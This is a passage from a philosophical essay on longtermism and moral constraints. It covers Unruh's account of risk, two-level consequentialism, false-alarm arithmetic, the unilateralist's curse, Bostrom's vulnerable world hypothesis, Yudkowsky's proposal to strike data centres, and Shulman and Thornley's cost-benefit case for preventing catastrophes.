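Charlotte Unruh, who also denies that we have a duty to make the future go best, offers a solution that does not require devoting one's life to posterity. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), she accepts that constraints cover distant harms. For example, people have a reason not to tip a chemical into a well if they know it will eventually poison someone, even if they cannot tell who will suffer or when. She also doubts that our ordinary freedom to take small risks, such as cooking with gas, solves the problem, because a shopping trip is almost certain to cause harm over a long enough period.

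Unruh argues instead that the trip doesn't increase anyone's risk. Suppose Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it will probably fall off. She exposes the drivers below to a new danger. Now suppose a rock is already there and Ann swaps it for an equally dangerous one. The new rock may fall at a different time and hit a different driver, but the swap doesn't raise any driver's risk. A trip to the supermarket resembles the swap, because for any person in the distant future it is as likely to prevent a given harm as to cause it. Unruh concludes that any remaining reason against the trip is too weak to make it wrong.

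MacAskill and Mogensen reject this kind of defence because of a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. The ambulance would improve everyone's chance of survival, but buying it still seems wrong. Unruh answers that the constraint applies to each kind of harm separately, not to a person's prospects overall. The ambulance increases everyone's risk of being run over, even though it lowers their total risk of death. A shopping trip doesn't make any particular kind of remote harm more likely, so the constraint doesn't forbid it.

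Knowing that an act will cause somebody's death may still seem a reason not to do it. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, describes a health officer running an urgent vaccination campaign. Two stores hold the same vaccine, with the same proportion of contaminated vials, and there is no time to test them. Using the second store is slightly more convenient and seems permissible, even though different people will fall ill. Unruh thinks the victims may deserve compensation and the officer should take reasonable precautions, but the choice of store raised nobody's risk of falling ill. Unruh also explores the stronger view that when an act raises nobody's risk, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

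This seems a convincing answer for shopping trips, whose remote effects we have no reason to expect to be harmful rather than beneficial. It is less complete for a large malaria programme, because Greaves's point about cluelessness means we can't assume that the programme leaves every future person's risks unchanged. The constraint could still forbid a policy such as leaving toxic waste to leak, where there is good evidence that the policy makes harm to later people more likely. Constraints would then protect people in the far future, who would otherwise only count towards the total that critics fear will override those constraints.

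Unruh's test also distinguishes the attack on Germany from the unnoticed effects of everyday life. The attack would raise each German's risk of death from almost nothing to near certainty, so the constraint would apply fully. But her argument is about when a constraint applies and doesn't address when it gives way, so a threshold deontologist could agree with all of it and still let the president attack, if they thought a one in a million chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives was equivalent to saving ten billion.

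## Would extreme acts improve the long-run path?

Suppose that killing innocent people is wrong only when it makes the outcome worse. The case for Häggström's president to attack Germany then depends on whether attacking is the best thing he can do for the long run. Many consequentialists think such acts almost never are. In their view, someone whose calculations favour a massacre has nearly always made a mistake, one likely to hurt later generations as well as the people who die.

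### Judging an act and deciding what to do

Consequentialism is a theory of what makes acts right, but it doesn't follow that people should make decisions by estimating the results of each act. Sidgwick drew this distinction in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), where he argued that people may bring about more happiness by acting on other motives than by always aiming at it. Airlines similarly try to keep passengers safe by making pilots work through a checklist before every take-off, even when a pilot feels sure nothing is wrong.

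The British philosopher R. M. Hare developed the idea, which philosophers call two-level consequentialism, in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they have absorbed, such as keeping promises and not killing. At the critical level, they use consequences to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an archangel who knows everything, thinks instantly and has no biases, and so could work out the best act every time without needing principles. People are short of time and knowledge and tend to favour themselves, so Hare thought they would usually do best by sticking to good principles, even when breaking one seemed likely to help.

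Naive consequentialism takes the opposite approach, judging each act by one's own direct estimate of its results without allowing for error or indirect effects. Several leading longtermists have warned against it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill writes that calculations that seem to justify harm by its good results are almost never correct in practice. He also endorses side constraints, as Bramble notes in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* (2023). In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord warns that when something immense is at stake and others are slow to act, people feel entitled to do whatever it takes. He adds that one person acting this way could discredit everyone else trying to protect humanity.

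In a 2022 essay on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky warned more broadly against maximising anything. He argued that it is perilous because it means giving up everything else for one goal. That is safe only if you have chosen the right goal and can tell how well you are achieving it, and nobody can define or measure the value of the far future with much confidence. A mistaken goal does less harm when people pursue it in moderation. For example, a donor who overrates a vaccine laboratory wastes some money, but may kill people for nothing if they are also prepared to kill for it.

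In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2008) gives a reason to expect errors in one particular direction. He suggests that evolution shaped people to overthrow corrupt leaders in the sincere belief that they would rule better, and then to use the power for themselves. If so, the feeling that it would be noble to seize power is poor evidence that anyone else would benefit. Yudkowsky compares this to running on "corrupted hardware". He proposes a rule that sounds contradictory: for the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power even when that would benefit the tribe. He avoids the more sensible-sounding "even when it *seems* to benefit the tribe" because he expects people to reply that in their own case it really would.

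Yudkowsky offers little evidence for the evolutionary story, but his rule only requires that people tend to misjudge in their own favour, whatever the reason. *Managing risks while trying to do good* suggests a less sinister reason. People often win admiration for trying to do good before anyone has seen the results, so even someone with no interest in power may overrate a dramatic rescue.

### When most alarms are false

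A made-up example shows how much damage rare errors can do. Suppose that out of every 10,000 occasions on which someone considers doing a grave harm, one is a true emergency, in which the harm would prevent something far worse and nothing else would. The agent has good judgement. They recognise 90% of true emergencies and mistake only 1% of the other cases for emergencies. Over a million occasions, the numbers come out like this:

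| | True emergencies | Other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasions | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Agent decides to do the harm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |

When this agent decides that a grave harm is justified, the emergency is real less than 1% of the time (90 ÷ 10,089). False alarms outnumber correct ones by 111 to 1, because real emergencies are so rare that even a small error rate in the other cases produces almost all of the alarms.

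Someone who counts all future lives can accept this and still go ahead. Suppose the act would kill a million people and, in a true emergency, lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that reduction would save 10¹⁴ lives in expectation. A 0.9% chance of saving 10¹⁴ lives is worth about 900 billion lives, or about 900,000 times the number killed.

The answer changes if mistaken acts also make extinction more likely. Let g be the amount by which the act lowers the risk of extinction in a true emergency, and h the amount by which it raises the risk when the agent is wrong. Over the million occasions, the net reduction in risk is:

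90g − 9,999h

This is positive only if g is more than about 111 times h. An act that lowers the risk by one percentage point when the agent is right still makes humanity less safe overall if each mistake raises the risk by more than about 1 in 11,000. The number of future lives does not affect the comparison, because it multiplies the gains and the losses equally. A president who raised his estimate of future lives from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ would have to multiply both by a hundred million.

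A firm rule against grave harm would stop the agent from helping in the 90 true emergencies, but it would also prevent the 9,999 mistakes. Whether the rule does more good than harm depends on figures nobody knows. The table shows how many times larger than h the benefit g would have to be for acting to be worthwhile under other assumptions, assuming throughout that the agent recognises 90% of true emergencies.

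| True emergencies | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 | 111 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 111,111 | 11,111 | 111 |

If Yudkowsky is right about self-serving judgement, the left-hand column may be the best guide when the agent would gain power from the act. We can't get the other figures from history, because no one has ever had to kill innocent people to save humanity from extinction. That is some evidence that true emergencies are rare, but not enough to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million. The right-hand column is a problem for defenders of firm rules, because an agent who almost never raises a false alarm may need a benefit only slightly larger than the damage, or even smaller than the damage.

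### Trust, retaliation and precedent

The calculation counts against extreme acts only if mistakes damage the long-run path as well as the people they kill. There is good reason to expect this, because preventing pandemics and nuclear war depends on governments sharing information, admitting inspectors and believing one another's warnings. They would be much less willing to do any of this with a state that had killed millions of foreigners because of a private estimate of risk. Germany's allies France and Britain have nuclear weapons, and either might retaliate. Other leaders might also follow the president's example on worse evidence.

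Even modest damage of this kind would change the president's choice. If retaliation raised the risk of extinction by 1 in 2 million, it would cancel half the benefit of stopping the lunatic. A search by the German police would then be the better option if it had more than a 49.2% chance of finding him, compared with 99.2% if the attack had no side effects.

The same reasoning applies to the heir who murders a relative and gives the $1 million inheritance to AI safety. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the donation cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million. If lawful work on AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000 in total, and news of the murder would make that work 1% less effective, discovery would raise the risk by 1 in 100,000. Heirs are among the first people the police suspect, and the murder does more harm than good to humanity's prospects if the chance of getting caught is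 above 1 in 1,000.

Even a scandal that fades within a few decades can matter over the millions of years longtermists care about, because it can temporarily raise the risk of extinction, which is permanent. If governments stopped cooperating for twenty years and a pandemic killed everyone during that time, it wouldn't matter that trust would otherwise have recovered later.

The claim that an atrocity might have good indirect effects is harder to answer. The Second World War helped bring about the United Nations, and the shock of an attack on Germany might frighten governments into controlling dangerous weapons. Nobody can trace all these effects, so we can't be certain that every atrocity makes the future worse. But people ordinarily respond to an attack with retaliation and mistrust, while reform requires the survivors to draw the right lesson from it, and a planner has little control over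 that.

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Ord said that careful utilitarians almost never recommend killing, stealing or cheating for the greater good, because such acts damage reputations and cause subtler harms. He was speaking after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had said he wanted to give his fortune away. Ord suggested thinking of a person's character as a number, usually between −1 and +1, that multiplies their impact. Someone with great resources and a slightly negative number then does far more damage than someone with few resources and a very negative one. The scale is only an illustration, but it shows why someone who plans to affect the whole future has more reason than most people to care about honesty and restraint.

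Extreme acts also have to be compared with harmless ones. In *Living in the Hinge of History*, Crummett (2022) argues that only so many people can usefully work on dangers such as engineered viruses. For many others, the best way to help the long run may be to spread good values, build fairer societies and help people out of poverty, so that later generations can handle crises better. He thinks the troubling implications of longtermism may therefore never arise in practice. That seems plausible for most people deciding what to do with their lives. It is less reassuring for a president who has to respond to a particular threat within hours, because gradual social improvements won't help him find the person behind it.

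### The unilateralist's curse

The error calculation assumed a single agent, but many people may be able to do the same harmful thing, and only one of them has to go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes mistakes much more common. Suppose ten people independently consider an act that would in fact do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one of them acts is about 65%. For N people who each err with probability p, the chance of at least one wrongful act is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

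The problem resembles one in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has overestimated the prize the most. In the model, it arises even though everyone cares only about the common good and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, because the most optimistic person decides for all of them. One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

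The curse raises the ratio of mistaken to justified extreme acts. If ten people with the same judgement consider each case independently, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm rises from 1% to 9.6%, while the chance that at least one recognises a true emergency rises only from 90% to nearly 100%. There are then about 956 mistaken acts for each justified one, compared with 111 for a single agent.

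Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They could share their evidence first. If they can't, each could ask how good the act would be if everyone else's estimate were lower than their own. In one of the models, a single agent should act whenever the estimated value is above zero, but if there are four agents, each should act only if their estimate is at least as large as the typical error. They could also leave the decision to the group or to existing laws while still disagreeing in private. If the ten people in the first example voted and acted only with a majority, the chance of a wrongful act would fall from 65% to about 1 in 6,800.

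That figure assumes their errors are independent, which might not be true of ten people who share a moral theory and read the same estimates of extinction risk. If all ten made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful act would be 10% with or without a vote. A group of convinced longtermists would therefore learn more from people who don't share their assumptions than from one another. The curse can also lead to too little action. Where any one state can block a treaty, the most pessimistic state decides, and a good treaty may fail.

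The principle also has a poor historical record, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to them presumably wanted them kept secret, so a vote among those people would probably have stopped him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue that acting alone has generally been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have kept past dissidents from acting too often. They also suggest that the vote might include everyone the act affects, and this wider vote could have supported Ellsberg.

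Ellsberg's example is a poor model for extreme acts in any case. He gave the public information it could use to make up its own mind, whereas the president would kill the people who had most reason to object. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that society often copes well with individuals' mistakes. For example, a researcher can safely pass a promising drug on for further testing even if it might have side effects, because later trials are there to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse is most worrying with very unlikely disasters, weak regulation or new technology, where such safeguards are missing and estimates vary widely. Most threats of extinction fit that description.

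### Good evidence and the wrong reason

Everything so far depends on facts about the agent and the world, which can change. Bramble argues that longtermists mostly recommend moderate policies because they can't yet predict the very long-term effects of more radical ones. If it became clear which acts would fill the distant future with happy people, he argues, longtermism would call for huge sacrifices to bring that about. On his view, even with MacAskill's rule against harming people, societies might have to leave many of their members with poor healthcare, education and food.

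For people who judge acts only by their results, better knowledge would remove the protection against harm too. Imagine a doctor at a remote research station who discovers that a healthy colleague's blood contains rare antibodies. Taking all of it would kill him, but it would speed up work on a vaccine enough to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, that saves a million lives in expectation. The colleague refuses. The doctor has excellent evidence, has nothing to gain personally, and can make the death look like an accident, so there will be no scandal, retaliation or precedent. No one else could make the same decision.

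Most people think the doctor must not kill him. The arguments about error, trust and the unilateralist's curse don't explain why, because the example removes the facts they depend on. Even in more realistic cases, they seem to give the wrong explanation, as Torres complained. Killing everyone in Germany would be wrong mainly because of what it would do to the Germans, rather than because of its effect on future treaties.

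Balwit recognises part of the problem in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, where she worries about someone who understands longtermism, has thought carefully, and still concludes that they should do harm. She leaves open whether longtermism is more likely than other ideologies to lead people to that conclusion. The good character of other longtermists may not restrain such a person if they think that this case is different.

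*The rights objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) discusses how utilitarians might best respond to the charge that their theory permits killing innocent people for the greater good. Hare answered that people acquire their moral intuitions for ordinary life. A well-brought-up person would be horrified by the doctor even if the killing were for the best, because anyone who could put that horror aside would be dangerous in normal situations. So two-level consequentialists expect the horror and don't regard it as evidence against their theory. This is a fair reason to trust intuitions less in bizarre cases, but it doesn't show that the intuition is mistaken, since anyone who believes in rights would expect the same horror.

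Yudkowsky openly accepts the conclusion. He considers replying that no human could have the certainty philosophers' examples require, but he thinks this would be a dodge. Real societies face such choices, since any legal system implicitly sets how many innocent people may go to prison so that guilty ones do. He sees the ban on sacrificing one person for several as a correction for human error, so he would not apply it to a society of artificial minds that made accurate estimates and that power could not corrupt. He says that beings who exaggerated the harm they did to others would need the opposite rule, or they would be afraid to breathe in case they used someone else's oxygen.

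A difficulty with this answer is that the rule may stop working once people know why they have it. The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could live by deep moral commitments while regarding them as merely useful. Someone who thinks the ban on killing exists only to correct bad judgement will be tempted to make an exception whenever their own judgement seems good, and it is most likely to seem good to overconfident people. Sidgwick accepted that it might sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. That gives the doctor an argument for secretly killing the colleague and then teaching students never to do the same. A two-level consequentialist can reply that the best policy is to become someone who wouldn't seriously consider killing, even if that occasionally means missing a chance to do good.

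Rule consequentialists go further and say that the doctor acts wrongly even if the killing has the best results, because they think an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Rules that let doctors secretly kill their colleagues for tiny reductions in extinction risk would lead to many more mistaken killings than justified ones, so they would not be the best rules. Bostrom and colleagues mention that a rule consequentialist could treat norms against acting alone as moral principles and not just useful advice.

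But rule consequentialists usually want some exception for disasters. Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), the best-known recent defence of the theory, includes a rule that people should prevent disaster even if they have to break other rules to do it. If a 1 in 100 million risk of extinction counted as a disaster, the doctor could use this exception. A rule consequentialist can restrict the exception to highly probable disasters, and has a better reason for doing so than a threshold deontologist, because a looser exception would lead to more false alarms. The colleague would then be safe from the doctor, but the reason would still be the mistakes that other people would make under a looser rule.

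## What may governments do in the name of the long run?

A doctor who kills a colleague for the sake of humanity has no authority over him, but governments claim the authority to tax people, quarantine them, imprison them and send them to war, and most people accept some of this. So critics who object that a state's plan to protect the future is coercive also have to explain why it coerces too much, or whose agreement the state should have had. States can also affect the future more reliably than donors can. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, point out that governments spend trillions of dollars and make rules that may last for generations. Worries about acting on tiny probabilities therefore count for less against a state than against a single donor.

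### If anyone could destroy a city

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for harsh state measures to protect civilisation. Bostrom begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in 1933. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

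Szilard could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists would soon have made it too. The American government could have closed every physics department, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason. After the first few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informants, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up and fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

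Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and they have no reliable way to settle their most serious disputes with one another. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

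Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold well below extinction because he thinks even disasters of this size could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. Fifteen per cent of eight billion people is 1.2 billion, so someone who gave no weight to future generations could still accept his argument.

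### Watching everyone

Bostrom considers milder remedies first and finds them incomplete. Persuading would-be destroyers to change their minds, for example, achieves little if one attacker is enough. If one person in a million is willing to destroy a city, there are about 8,000 such people in the world, and persuading half of them leaves 4,000. Since nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require, he estimates that halving the number of willing people might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

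Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need two things, one of which is policing good enough to stop almost any individual from preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, whose cameras and microphones send everything to computers for analysis. If the software finds something suspicious, an official watches the footage and may send the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Without such a system, a frightened state might lock up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been lost, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

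The other requirement is global governance strong enough to stop states from using such weapons and to make each state police its own people. A country that refused because it valued privacy too highly would endanger everyone else, much as a failed state does when it shelters terrorists. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single superpower able to impose order in an emergency would be enough.

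He doesn't say that governments should do all this. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and he acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might end political progress. He claims that the hypothesis gives us a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that the reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. For the nearer term, he suggests modest measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine to do it.

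He goes further and considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a reliable one would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give governments only days or hours to respond. He admits that this would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", but thinks the risk might be worth accepting. Someone persuaded by this argument would have a reason to start building before there was any sign of danger.

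Counting future people would greatly lower the risk needed to justify detaining someone. Suppose a government detains anyone with at least a 1% chance of using a weapon to destroy a city of a million people. Each detention then saves at least 10,000 lives in expectation. If the weapon could kill everyone now alive, the same standard would justify detaining anyone with at least about a 1 in 800,000 chance of using it. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the threshold falls to 1 in 10 billion, and nobody could prove they were below it.

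### The danger from the people in charge

Some longtermists reply that Bostrom is worried about the wrong people. States and large companies are mostly responsible for nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change, and the same may be true of dangerous new biotechnology and AI. If so, watching ordinary citizens would do little to prevent extinction, and governments should focus on arms control and corporate regulation instead. Bostrom partly agrees, saying that better domestic surveillance might do nothing to prevent conflict between states and could make it worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments' power to tax and conscript their people.

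This is a good reply for the world as it is now, but it wouldn't hold if anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home. Bostrom's thought experiment is about what governments should do in that situation, so it is a poor guide to what they should do before they have evidence that the situation will arise.

A second reply is that surveillance makes permanent tyranny more likely, and permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe. Suppose that once the system exists, someone has a 0.1% chance each year of using it to seize power permanently. Over a century, that adds up to about 9.5%. If the tyranny would be as bad as extinction, the system is worth having only if it lowers the risk of extinction in that century by more than 9.5 percentage points. As with Strong World Government, the number of future lives makes no difference to the comparison.

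But the case for surveillance is much weaker if it prevents only disasters that humanity would survive and recover from. Suppose it would certainly save 1.2 billion people from such a disaster. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, that benefit would be outweighed if surveillance also raised the chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction by more than about 1 in 83,000. Someone who followed this arithmetic would then have to reject surveillance and let those people die. In reality, so large a disaster might itself lead to extinction or tyranny, which would count in favour of surveillance. Longtermism can therefore make either policy look compulsory because of a very small change in a probability that nobody can measure, so it doesn't reliably favour the harsher one.

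States might also keep emergency powers after the emergency has passed. In 1922, during serious violence, Northern Ireland's parliament passed a Special Powers Act that allowed internment without trial. The act was supposed to last a year, but parliament kept renewing it and made it permanent in 1933. It remained in force until 1973. By contrast, most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 expired after two years, as planned. Two cases can't show how often emergency powers outlast emergencies, but these suggest that an expiry date protects people only if later politicians are willing to let the powers lapse.

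Bostrom's surveillance system would be especially hard to hold to an expiry date. Unlike a pandemic, knowledge of how to make a weapon doesn't go away, so officials could always say that the danger was as great as ever. The philosopher Ross Mittiga argues that legitimate governments may use emergency powers when enough is at stake, and that climate change may be a continuing emergency of this kind. Schmidt and Barrett answer that most theorists think a state can lose its legitimacy by behaving badly enough, but few think it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good. They add that a perpetual state of emergency should worry longtermists in particular, because it could make bad values or totalitarian rule permanent.

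### Bombing a data centre

Bostrom's proposals are hypothetical, but Yudkowsky has made a real one. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he argued that if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should be willing to destroy the data centre in an air strike, and that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

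Yudkowsky was describing force that states would use openly, under a publicly announced rule. A government that knows the rule can stop building, and the governments that enforce it have to answer to their citizens and to other states. A person who attacks a laboratory or an engineer gives the victims no such chance, answers to nobody beforehand, and leaves every competing laboratory free to carry on. Yudkowsky has rejected violence of this kind, so critics who call his essay a call for terrorism misread it. Still, someone who believes that a particular laboratory is about to kill everyone may not care much about the difference.

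A strike isn't lawful just because states carry it out. A treaty normally binds only the countries that join it, and the United Nations Charter forbids attacks on other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. If a country agreed to inspections and then built a secret data centre, the others could at least say it had broken its word. But Yudkowsky's essay also covered countries that had never agreed to anything. He would presumably call a strike on them self-defence. To justify that claim, states have usually had to show that an attack on them was under way or imminent, and experts disagree about whether large training runs threaten anyone's survival.

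Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a more gradual procedure in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The major powers would first tell a country that its planned data centre frightened them, ask it not to build, and warn that they would have to destroy the building if it went ahead. They would use sabotage, cyberattacks or conventional air strikes only after that. This is closer to how people ordinarily think states should use force, because it gives the other side several chances to avoid the attack. The states making the threat would still have to be right about the danger.

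As a rough calculation, suppose a strike would certainly stop a dangerous training run but had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed five billion people. The strike would then kill 50 million people in expectation. Even if we count only the eight billion people now alive, the strike would be worth making if the training run had more than about a 1 in 160 chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is far greater than that, so his argument doesn't depend on future generations.

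Counting future lives changes the threshold less than one might expect, because nuclear war threatens them too. Ord has put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at 5%, and of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1%, which suggests that about one such war in fifty would be an existential catastrophe. The strike would then add a 1 in 5,000 risk of existential catastrophe, and the training run would have to be more dangerous than that. If future lives were counted only among the benefits of the strike, the threshold would be 1 in 2 million.

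### Paying for safety by ordinary standards

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can do a great deal to prevent extinction without relying on longtermism. Their argument rests on cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. An agency estimates how much people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, and uses that estimate to decide how much to spend on saving a life.

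Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people at 17% over the next century, or 1.85% over the next decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a set of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring waste water for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The most cautious version of their calculation runs:

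- a cut of 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation;
- at $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, these are worth $1.27 trillion;
- discounted at 7% a year for ten years, they are worth $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The measures look much better under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable.

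| Assumptions | Value to Americans | Value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by 0.1 points, living Americans only | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| Risk falls by 0.1 points, all Americans | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points, all Americans | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| The same, with $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate | $8 trillion | $20 |

The weakest figure is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the figure means but is hardly evidence that it is right. On the most cautious assumptions, the measures stop being worth their cost to all Americans if they lower the risk by less than 0.06 percentage points. The case for preparing for pandemics is stronger, because Shulman and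 Thornley can justify it by the cost of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19, without assuming anything about extinction.

Shulman and Thornley give longtermism a limited role because they think the usual argument for it would justify policies that go too far. A government that followed the argument would make enormous sacrifices now for a tiny reduction in risk. It might pay researchers to abandon any slightly dangerous technology, or build underground colonies whose residents would be permanently isolated. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it. They think imposing it would also be open to moral objections.

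They also argue that it would achieve little more than their own proposal. The best ways to reduce the risk of extinction already pass a cost-benefit test, and later measures add less because they overlap with earlier ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the other lowers it by only another 0.25.

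This is plausible, but it won't satisfy someone who maximises expected value. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives at stake and the harsher policy lowered the risk of extinction by only another 0.01 percentage points, it would save 10 billion of them in expectation. Shulman and Thornley's case against the harsher policy has to rest mainly on what citizens are willing to accept. They say longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and should commit to doing so in private as well as in public. Otherwise people will reasonably fear that longtermists in power would impose burdens on them, and will refuse to work with longtermists even on measures that benefit everyone.

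Longtermism still has a place in Shulman and Thornley's scheme, because citizens may care about posterity and be willing to pay for it. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things that do little for people now, such as shelters from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Longtermists may try to persuade people to give more. In one survey Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who thought extinction was uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

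Cost-benefit analysis doesn't rule out coercion, though. At $140 a person per year, fitting every American with a freedom tag would cost about $460 billion over a decade. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious figures, that would be worth paying if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by just over 0.07 percentage points. If each person would also pay $1,000 a year to avoid being watched, counting that loss raises the total cost to nearly $3.8 trillion, and the tags would have to remove almost a third of the risk to be worth it. But this still treats liberty as a cost that large enough benefits can outweigh. Imprisoning a small number of innocent people could pass the same test if everyone else would pay enough to feel safer, so cost-benefit analysis needs to be used within limits set by rights.

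### Who has to agree?

Under most theories of legitimacy, a state needs the agreement of the people it rules. Depending on the theory, citizens must consent to its rule, take part in a fair democratic process, or be able to accept its laws for reasons that make sense to them. Schmidt and Barrett think longtermism conflicts especially clearly with these requirements, since most citizens don't share its priorities.

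One could also call a government undemocratic if it ignores future people, since today's decisions affect them too. But giving them votes in proportion to their numbers would make whoever cast those votes a dictator. If 10¹⁴ future people had one vote each, they would outnumber living voters by 12,500 to one, and somebody alive today would have to vote for them. An official who can speak for future people, publish objections and delay a decision gives them some representation without this danger.

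Even if future people would consent to a measure, their consent wouldn't justify imposing it on someone else, just as a patient who needs a kidney can't authorise a surgeon to take one from another person. Future people might be glad that a government had imprisoned innocent suspects to keep humanity alive, but it is the suspects who would lose their freedom, and they can be asked now. A fair vote may be enough for a measure that falls on everyone, such as a tax, but a majority can't consent on behalf of a few people who would bear a much heavier burden. To impose that burden, the state needs the kind of justification it would need to detain anyone, such as evidence against that person and a chance for them to challenge it in court.

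Proportionality usually requires that a harm not be excessive compared with the good it does, but this no longer restrains anyone if the good includes 10¹⁴ lives. One way to restore the limit is to extend Shulman and Thornley's approach from spending to coercion, so that the benefits to people now alive must be large enough to justify any serious restriction on their freedom. Quarantine during a deadly epidemic easily passes this test, and surveillance might pass it in Bostrom's world of home-made nuclear weapons, but detaining someone because of a 1 in 10 billion chance fails it. A drawback is that the rule would forbid some restrictions that protect only later generations, though a government could still ask citizens to accept these voluntarily or vote to pay for alternatives.

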